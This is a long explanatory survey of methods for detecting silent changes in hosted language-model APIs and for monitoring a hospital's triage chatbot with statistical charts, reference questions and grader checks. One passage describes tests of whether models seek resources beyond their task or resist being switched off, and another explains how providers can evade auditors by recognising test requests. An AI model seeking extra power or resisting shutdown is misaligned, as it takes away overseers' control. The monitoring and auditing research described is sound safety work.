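"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference copy. The researchers had models continue fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens. With 25 fragments and ten answers to each, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting lower-precision weights or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

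Versions with a large discrepancy between them did not always differ much in quality. On programming tasks, the discrepancy between two versions accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Later studies found the method weaker. Cai and colleagues used it on 8-bit versions of small models and detected the substitution less than 20% of the time. With larger models, the test did no better than chance if the provider sent only 20% of requests to the 8-bit version.

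*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that companies honestly serving the same model choose different temperatures, system prompts and other settings, usually without documenting them. When the researchers set the alarm threshold high enough to accept these differences, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The company's own method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 honest endpoints, and detected 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of audits in its four main tests. It needs a local copy of the model's weights to score each answer, so outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids the problem of differences between providers, but a new default temperature could still set off the alarm.

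Short answers can reveal a lot about a model if the questions are well chosen. For example, each language model tends to favour particular numbers when asked to pick one at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use such tendencies to identify models. They ask five questions that require a choice from a fixed list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and collect 50 answers to each. They then compare how often each option appears in these answers with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source.

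An audit of this kind takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For each of four models that the researchers examined closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. They designed it to catch dishonest resellers, but it could also check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its current answers with ones stored a month earlier. The experiments swapped whole models, though, and a small update to one model would be harder to detect.

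*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring endpoints over time. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests and uses a permutation test to compare the meaning of the answers with a baseline. It adds up the evidence from successive checks, so a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. In controlled tests with hourly checks, it detected a new model version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

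### Log probabilities of a single token

A chatbot's text shows which tokens the model picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 60% to 63%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 4,000 answers from before the update and another 4,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Log probabilities show the shift directly, although server load and hardware cause small fluctuations in them.

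Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, makes use of this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which an API typically returns between 5 and 20. After several requests in each period, they average each token's log probability and calculate

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared. If three tokens averaged −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in June and −0.35, −1.80 and −3.65 in July, the absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, and *S* is 0.20. A permutation test gives the p-value. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers fill in the lowest value on that list, because the missing token cannot have been more likely than that.

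A one-letter reply to an unrelated prompt can reveal that a model's medical advice has changed, because further training usually adjusts all of the model's weights and so also shifts that reply.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered each of five small open models in 58 ways, by training it on between 1 and 512 extra conversations, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise. They compared their method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

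| Method | AUC | Share of weights removed before reliable detection | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 or fewer | $0.14 |

*Costs at the prices of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. "Reliable" means an AUC of at least 0.9.*

The 95% confidence intervals for log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the benchmark (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the experiment does not clearly show that the new method is better overall. Its advantages are its lower price and greater sensitivity to small changes. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

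All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute kind of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary training.

The published token counts imply that the $0.14 pays for one request an hour. Each test in the experiment compared ten replies with ten others, so a monitor on this budget would need about ten hours of data after a change to match the experiment's sensitivity.

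### A survey of 189 endpoints

Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The tracking periods for all endpoints add up to 42.8 years, which gives an average of about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the seven companies that mainly serve them also had more changes per endpoint, about 1.1 a year, compared with about 0.27 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still change its precision or the software or hardware it runs on.

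The survey found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the researchers tracked from June to December 2025. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint changed once during the same months. The researchers tracked OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so finding no changes puts the 95% upper limit at about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

These figures cover only large and fairly sudden changes, because the researchers used a strict alarm rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens had typically become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule had to be strict because a p-value threshold of 5% would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms in about 375,000 hourly comparisons,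 even if no model had ever changed. The permutation test also assumes that answers from an unchanged service are interchangeable, which is doubtful if server load differs between the two periods.

With this threshold, the 37 changes are unlikely to be due to chance. But the survey was far less sensitive than the laboratory test, which could often detect a single training step. It could also miss a gradual rollout, because each comparison covers only two neighbouring days. The survey detected no changes at OpenAI, which means that nothing large happened overnight, but smaller updates are still possible.

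None of the providers that the researchers contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 may be the same event, since they appeared on the free and paid versions of one model. However, when Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint at Parasail, another hosting company, in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

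### Near-ties between two tokens

Most APIs do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues received them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, and Anthropic did not offer them when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later looked for prompts that reveal small changes through the text alone (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). With these prompts, which they call border inputs, two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

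Suppose two tokens both have a score of 2.00, and an update raises one of them to 2.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap in scores is magnified a thousandfold, and the probability rises to 99.995%. A handful of answers will then show that the other token has disappeared. If one token already had a clear lead, a low temperature would instead hide the update, because the model would pick that token both before and after.

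Chauvin and colleagues derive a general formula for how much an answer reveals about a small change in the weights. With two tokens, the amount is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) / *T*²

where *p* is the probability of one token and *T* is the temperature. At an exact tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 0.25 as the temperature falls, so the value grows without limit. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the value falls to zero.

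Border inputs are easy to find. Even at temperature 0, rounding differences on the servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, so answers to the same prompt vary. The researchers send each of many very short prompts three times and keep those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are evenly tied, all three answers agree with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so this test detects the tie 75% of the time.

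They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and send each input three more times at every later check. If all five inputs are evenly tied between two answers, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times for every input in only about 1 in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵). A changed model, whose ties have broken, does so in almost every check.

In tests on nine small open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at that price. Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.88 for $67 a year at temperature 0, so the temperature of 1 used in the earlier comparison may partly explain its poor result there.

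The researchers also searched for border inputs at 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one at 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and at 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included models that had to reason before answering. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models.

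In a separate trial they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log probability survey, though the endpoints and alarm rules were different. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

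A tester has to find border inputs for each model and may have to find new ones after every change. The inputs carried over to some extent between companies serving the same model, and hardly at all between different models. The method also needs a low temperature, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 accept only the default. If a model's reasoning before the answer is hidden, the tester cannot see the first token.

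### Measuring a change in disposition

An alarm from a one-token test shows that something has changed but not what. To find out whether a model has become more willing to help with harmful requests, for example, researchers have to ask it relevant questions and have a person or another model judge the answers. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests such a method the way a laboratory tests a scale.

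Kaplan measures a model's disposition, or stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that people can switch it off. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model turns down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs. Another language model labels the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage labeled acceptable.

To find the false-alarm rate, Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice and compared the two rounds. The true difference was zero, so any apparent change was noise. On the resources questions, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance.

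Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the method would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this was about 3 percentage points on the resources questions when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 8 points when it did not. Most of the noise came from the model's own variation and little from the labelling, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

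The method also needs to detect real drift. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, which is within the noise.

A monitor that tests only one reasoning setting can therefore miss a large change. If a provider lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, a problem that earlier tests missed might appear in the answers. Kaplan's results come from deliberately training two small open models, and the study did not test closed models or real updates by providers.

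Rare behaviour is especially hard to track. Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model.

### What the tests can miss

Many detected changes are harmless. At one endpoint in the log probability survey, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Parasail's new hardware may not have affected the quality of its answers either. Miao and colleagues found that a different system prompt or sampling setting could trigger their test even when the model was the same. A sensitive test is therefore most useful as a cheap way to decide when to look more closely at the answers people depend on.

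A harmful change can also leave the first token unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by raising the probability that the model stops. A safety filter that reacts only to medical questions would not affect the reply to "x", and neither would a rule that sends only long conversations to a cheaper model.

Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to find as well. During Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 initially went to the wrong servers. An hourly monitor would have hit one of those servers about once every five days. Even if the share had stayed at its peak of 16%, the misrouted replies would have needed log probabilities that differed from the normal ones by more than 6 on average to push *S* above 1.0. (Claude's API did not return log probabilities anyway.)

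A provider can deceive testers by answering their requests with the advertised model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. Testers are easy to recognise if they send the letter "x" every hour or use a well-known benchmark. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes them harder to recognise by using natural-looking questions and sending each one only once. According to *DiFR* (2025), this method compares each answer with about 100 answers from a local copy of the model, so it does not work for models with secret weights.

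This kind of deception is a more realistic worry with an unknown reseller than with a large developer that updates its own model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing it would damage a provider's reputation more than being caught making an undisclosed update.

Providers could settle some of these doubts with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test with a small model, using one reduced the server's output by about 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. The provider has to cooperate, and a certificate would not reveal a bug in the certified software.

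Public chat interfaces are the hardest products to test because they offer no log probabilities and usually no control over temperature. Testing the same model through the API does not replace testing the product itself, as the changes to Claude Code showed.

Text comparisons still work in a chat interface, but Miao and colleagues' 250 requests would require 250 new conversations. Vasilyev got 110 scores a day from each chatbot with four conversations, because each prompt asked for many judgements at once.

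## How to monitor a chatbot that people depend on

Suppose a hospital's website offers patients a triage assistant built on a model that another company hosts. Patients with symptoms such as breathlessness use it to decide whether to come in. The hospital can use a one-letter test to detect changes in the model cheaply, but it also needs to know whether the advice has become more dangerous and, if so, what to do that day.

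Few hospitals monitor their AI tools this closely. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored such tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. The healthcare-quality organisation IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because nobody yet sells ready-made software for continuous monitoring. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for guidance on methods. A hospital therefore has to assemble its own programme, largely from techniques that factories, surgeons and software engineers already use.

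### Recording what is running

The hospital first lists every component that can change an answer, including the model and its settings, the system prompt, the search index and the website. Each component needs a version label and a named person who approves changes to it. If the provider offers a snapshot of the model, the hospital requests that instead of an alias and notes the snapshot's planned retirement date.

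Software records how each answer was produced. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, recommends recording at least the exact model identifier that the API returns, the time of the request and all the generation settings. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to separate the vendor's changes from local ones, such as new equipment or a different mix of patients. If a hospital rewrites its system prompt on Tuesday, anyone investigating strange answers on Wednesday should be able to see that change easily in the log.

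### Writing the questions

Clinicians write 200 reference questions. Half describe emergencies, a quarter describe problems that need attention within three days, and the rest describe problems that can wait or be treated at home. Emergencies make up a much smaller share of real patients' questions, but they are overrepresented here because a changed answer could kill someone. The milder cases are needed to detect an assistant that sends everyone to hospital, since it would get every emergency right.

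For each question, the clinicians decide in advance which levels of care are acceptable and which warning signs the answer must mention. They include questions the assistant once got wrong and some borderline cases where a small change in the model could change the advice.

Another 50 questions are kept hidden from the staff who adjust the system prompt. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on both reused and new questions. If scores rise on the familiar questions but not on the hidden ones, the staff have probably tuned the prompt to the test. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that hidden cases stop being independent once their results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases does not by itself prevent this. The hospital should therefore move a hidden question to the ordinary set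 after it has informed a few decisions, and hide its replacement from the people who revise the assistant.

### Learning what is normal

Before launch, the hospital asks the assistant each of the 200 questions 20 times over two weeks, at different hours, and collects 4,000 answers. These show how much the advice varies while the product is, as far as anyone knows, unchanged. They also show which kinds of question get unstable answers and should therefore be passed to a nurse.

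If all 20 answers to a question were "go to hospital", the assistant could still give other advice up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. A single "wait at home" after launch is therefore a reason to ask the question again at once, but it does not prove that anything has changed.

After launch, a program asks the chatbot every reference question once a day, in random order, starting a new conversation for each. It uses the hospital's website, as patients do, because a test through the API alone could miss a fault on the site.

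Daily testing reveals short episodes of unusual behavior. Wiese asked three unnamed model services the same 240 questions once a week for ten weeks, and people who did not know which model had answered scored the replies. One model became markedly worse in week 6. But the change-detection software required each stable period to last at least two weeks, so it could not have isolated an episode as short as Claude Opus 5's five unusual days.

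The hospital first scores the level of care the chatbot recommends, and then whether the answer mentions the necessary warning signs. It also tracks answer length, refusals and similarity to earlier answers as early signs of a change.

### Comparing two versions

When the provider releases a new version, the hospital can count how many questions get a different outcome. Abbas and colleagues define this share as

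*D* = *P*(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *x* is a question and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives it. For the triage assistant, the outcome is the recommended level of care, with an extra category for answers that don't recommend one.

Because answers vary from run to run, *D* is above zero even if the new version behaves exactly like the old one. The hospital first needs to compare two runs of the old version. Suppose those differ on 12 of the 200 questions (6%), while the old and new versions differ on 30 (15%). The gap suggests a real change. The clinicians should read all 30 pairs, because 30 changes towards "wait at home" would call for a different response from 18 towards more urgent care and 12 towards less.

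*D* does not measure changes within an outcome, as Abbas and colleagues point out. If an answer still recommends going to hospital but no longer tells the patient to call an ambulance if his lips turn blue, it would count as unchanged, so the hospital also has to score the content of the answers.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots one measure each day, with limits marking its normal range. The usual limits are the baseline average plus or minus three standard deviations (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). That paper is about predictive models, but the calculation works for any daily score.

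In the first round of Xiao and colleagues' study, 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers and 6.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's contained a major safety error. If the triage assistant starts at 3.3%, it makes an average of 6.6 such errors in 200 answers, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The upper limit is 14.2, so a day with 15 or more errors sets off an alarm. If the assistant doesn't change, this happens about once a year. If the error rate rises to 6%, each day has a 22% chance of an alarm, and the first alarm comes after four and a half days on average.

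The control chart treats each day separately, so it is slow to reveal a small rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from day to day. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes. After each answer, the running total becomes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

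Each answer changes a running total by *W*ₜ, which is ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) if the answer contains an error and ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀)) if it does not. Here *θ*₀ is the normal error rate and *θ*₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect. With rates of 3.3% and 6%, each answer with an error adds 0.598 and each error-free answer subtracts 0.028. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of error-free answers does not hide a later decline.

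The total drops by about 1.3 on a day with seven errors, though never below zero, and rises by about 1.9 on a day with 12. The hospital chooses the alarm threshold according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm. A threshold of about 6.1 gives roughly one false alarm a year, the same as the control chart.

| True rate of major errors | Average days to an alarm, control chart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
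| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3% (no change) | 350 | 350 |
| 4.5% | 26 | 12 |
| 6% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 1 |

*Approximate values for 200 independent answers a day, each with the same chance of an error.*

Real errors usually cluster on certain questions, so the daily total for a fixed set varies less than calculated here. Faults that last a few hours make it vary more. The hospital should therefore set its limits from the 4,000 baseline answers and use the formulas as a starting point. Dolin and colleagues' formula for a CUSUM that detects falling scores also needs correcting, because as printed it will eventually raise an alarm even if every score equals the target.

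### How many answers a comparison needs

The hospital may also want to compare two periods directly, for instance the weeks before and after an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.3% to 6% in a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs, for each period,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.033 × 0.967 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.027² ≈ 950

scored answers. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. At 200 answers a day, 950 take almost five days to collect. Xiao and colleagues' 150 questions, which produced five errors for one chatbot and nine for the other, would be far too few.

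The figure of 950 applies only if all answers are independent. If the hospital uses different questions in each period and runs each one five times, the five answers partly repeat the same information. The required number of answers then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so each period needs about 2,850 answers, or five answers to each of 570 questions.

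Asking the same questions in both periods removes the effect of stable differences between the questions and can reduce the number below 950. The result then applies only to those questions, and an update may have affected other complaints differently.

### Too many alarms

A hospital that scores several features of each answer and splits the results by complaint and urgency soon has 50 measures. If it tests each one every day at the 5% level, it should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 900 a year, so many that the staff would stop reading them.

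The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A change in any measure then has to be significant at the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, which still allows about one false alarm every 20 days. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. At the 0.1% level, comparing 3.3% with 6% takes about 2,070 answers per period instead of 950.

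A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The software sorts the day's 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, and so on up to 5%. It finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that measure and every measure before it. Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of this method designed for continuous monitoring.

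The hospital can avoid much of the problem by deciding in advance which two or three measures can trigger action, such as major errors and emergency patients whom the assistant sends home. Staff can use the other measures to find the cause of an alarm, but not to raise one.

Repeated testing causes false alarms even with a single measure. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. This practice gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. A CUSUM avoids this problem if the hospital sets the alarm threshold for the whole monitoring period.

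### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should first ask each failed question again ten times. Suppose the assistant used to send a patient with crushing chest pain home no more than 1% of the time. If that rate hasn't changed, the chance of three or more such answers in ten runs is at most about 1 in 9,000. If three or more appear, the hospital should switch the assistant off before looking for the cause.

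For less dangerous changes, staff can leave the assistant running while they compare the components one at a time.

| Comparison | Likely source if the results differ |
| --- | --- |
| The grader's new and old marks for the same stored answers | The grader |
| The website and the API, with the same model and system prompt | The website, memory or another component the hospital added |
| Answers with and without web search | The search index or the pages it returns |
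| The same snapshot at two hosting companies | One company's software, hardware or filters |
| The current snapshot and the previous one | The model |

Detailed logs make this search faster. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a product that uses audio from medical appointments to update patients' records. It works in four stages and can log the prompt, response and settings at each one. When a clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a relative's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, the developers traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote that stage's prompt and switched to better speech-recognition software, without rebuilding the other stages.

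*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate thresholds for investigating a system and for stopping it, and revalidating a suspended system before it returns to service. The triage assistant also needs a replacement while it is off. An earlier snapshot will work if the provider still offers it and the fault is not on the provider's servers. Otherwise, the website can show fixed emergency advice and the number for a nurse telephone line. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise checking the fallback before release, because switching off an automated safeguard can create a new danger. For the triage assistant, this check would include testing whether the telephone line can handle all of the hospital's online patients.

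Patients also need to hear about the fault. A notice on the website should give the dates and the kind of advice affected, and ask anyone who followed that advice and still has symptoms to get in touch. If the hospital has a log of each recommendation, staff can contact the patients at greatest risk directly. According to Duke University (2026), the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, included declining performance and near-misses among patient safety events in their 2025 guidance. The hospital can therefore report the fault through the system it already has for medication errors and falls.

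### Blocking an update until it passes

A hospital that controls when it adopts a new version can test it before any patient uses it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a check with three parts. A "production contract" states what the model must do, a set of tests covers each kind of risk separately, and a "compatibility gate" blocks the update for review if any category falls short. In the paper's example for a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, every structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules.

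A triage assistant needs different limits. If the hospital demanded no major errors in 200 answers, even an unchanged assistant with a 3.3% error rate would pass only about once in 800 attempts. A more workable rule is to let the new version's error rate exceed the current one's by no more than a fixed margin. If both versions have a true error rate of 3.3%, the hospital needs about 540 answers from each for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2.7 percentage points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The hospital can still require perfect results on a short list of unmistakable emergencies.

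Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend that the two versions answer the same hidden cases, that the assessors not know which version produced which answer, and that the hospital set the pass criteria before it sees the results.

Little evidence shows that release gates prevent harm. Chishti and colleagues tested their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. They found regressions, such as newer models that failed to produce structured data in the required form. But they chose their thresholds by intuition, and with so few runs they could not distinguish a change in the service from ordinary variation. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change, but random variation between runs would explain the result just as well.

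Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Hyperscribe's developer, show that a gate is practical in a working clinical product. They tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, using marking criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The first four versions had median scores of 83% to 84%, and the last three had about 95%. The rise coincided with a switch to newer underlying models, whereas earlier changes to prompts and data formats had made little difference. No version had a much lower median than the one before, so the results do not show whether the gate would have stopped a harmful update.

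A gate should not rely on the median, because the median can hide a decline in the worst answers, which matter most in a triage assistant. In the same results, the median barely moved between the first and third versions, from 84.0% to 83.6%, but the score that separates the worst quarter of notes from the rest fell from 54.2% to 50.0%.

A gate cannot stop changes that the provider makes behind an alias or on the servers that run a fixed snapshot. These changes reach patients before the hospital has tested them, so it still needs the daily tests.

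### When the grader changes

Clinicians cannot score 200 answers a day indefinitely, so most monitoring programmes use another language model to grade them. That model can make grading mistakes, and its provider can change it too.

Automated graders are especially poor at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight grader designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. They also cite a test in which pass-or-fail graders approved 89% to 100% of the answers about children that physicians had rated unsafe. A grader should therefore check for each required warning sign separately instead of judging whether the answer seems complete.

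A new version of the grader can make an unchanged assistant seem better or worse. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. A dashboard showing only the average would have recorded a moderate shift and missed that the scores had become almost useless. Liu's experiment with GPT-4o as the judge may have failed in a similarly hard-to-notice way.

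Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on answers of known quality before relying on it. If all its scores have shifted by a similar amount, users can recalibrate them. If it ranks the answers differently, they need to score the old answers again, and if it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad, they should not use it. The test should include ordinary answers, because the new version of Gemma looked clearly stricter on constructed examples but much less so on ordinary proposals.

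Li shows how to monitor a grader continuously. Clinicians mark a fixed set of stored answers once, and the grader regularly marks them again. The answers and the clinicians' marks stay fixed, so any lasting shift in the gap between the two sets of marks must come from the grader. Li measures the evidence for a shift as the winnings from a series of bets that the gap has moved. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and if the grader has not changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

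In Li's tests, this method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs after a switch from one Gemini version to another. After a change to stricter grading instructions, which also affected the main quality score, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product and the grader change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the grader, so clinicians should check some fresh answers themselves before they dismiss an alarm.

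The hospital could also run an open-weight grader on its own servers. Then no provider could change the grader without the hospital's knowledge, and patients' messages would stay inside the hospital.

### Leaked questions, private conversations and cost

A provider receives every reference question the hospital sends and might use those questions to train a later model. The assistant could then improve on the test without improving for patients. Wiese kept the study's questions private and stored them hashed to keep them out of training data, but a provider still has to receive the readable question to answer it. A contract that forbids training on the hospital's data gives more protection. A sudden improvement on old questions but not on new ones would be a warning sign that the model had been trained on the old ones.

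Reference questions also cannot cover everything patients ask. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of real cases, including those the grader found no fault with. If clinicians check 50 answers the grader passed each week and find no errors in four weeks, the rate of missed errors among such answers is probably below 1.5%.

This review requires staff to read conversations about people's health. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists privacy and the separation of data between organisations as obstacles to monitoring. Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 when they were searching for server faults. The hospital can ask patients for permission, remove names before review and limit who sees the text.

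It can also look for signs of drift without reading any conversations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of medical imaging, uses a CUSUM to track how often an AI system reports each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The same method, applied to the triage assistant's log, could show that the assistant had begun sending fewer people to hospital. A mild winter could also cause that drop, so the staff would then run the reference questions to see whether the advice had changed.

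Computing is a small part of the cost if the answers are short. At Li's price of $0.00156 per grading, grading 200 answers a day costs about $114 a year. Shah and colleagues spent about $10,000 grading some 57,000 long clinical notes, and at that rate the hospital would pay nearly $13,000 a year for the same daily number. Testing each new version of Hyperscribe cost about $3,600, including producing the notes.

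Clinicians' time is harder to find. In Shah and colleagues' study, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on the marking criteria, with a median of 18 minutes per case. If two clinicians each spend 18 minutes on each of the hospital's 250 questions, the set takes 150 hours to prepare. Reviewing 50 real conversations a week, at three minutes each, takes another 130 hours a year.

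## What reliability high-stakes uses should require

A hospital that tests its triage assistant every day still has to decide how much inconsistency it will accept. The main European and American rules for AI give no figure. Psychologists and makers of medical instruments have worked with such figures for decades, and some of their reasoning applies to chatbots.

### Cut-offs in psychology and medicine

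Koo and Li (2016) proposed a widely used scale for the intraclass correlation (ICC) in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. On this scale, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. They apply the scale to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate. In one of their examples, three raters score 30 people, and the ICC is 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. Koo and Li call this "good" to "excellent", so it would not satisfy a rule requiring excellent reliability.

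These labels are conventions, and Koo and Li point out that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* counts anything above 0.74 as excellent, so the label for an ICC of 0.76 depends on which paper a researcher cites.

Some researchers nevertheless use the labels as pass marks. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies Koo and Li's scale to measurements that robotic devices could use to assess patients' arms. In *Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy*, the reviewers accepted a diagnostic method only if its ICC was above 0.75 or its kappa above 0.81. They admitted that these thresholds were high for manual therapy, but chose them because the theory behind the treatment is disputed.

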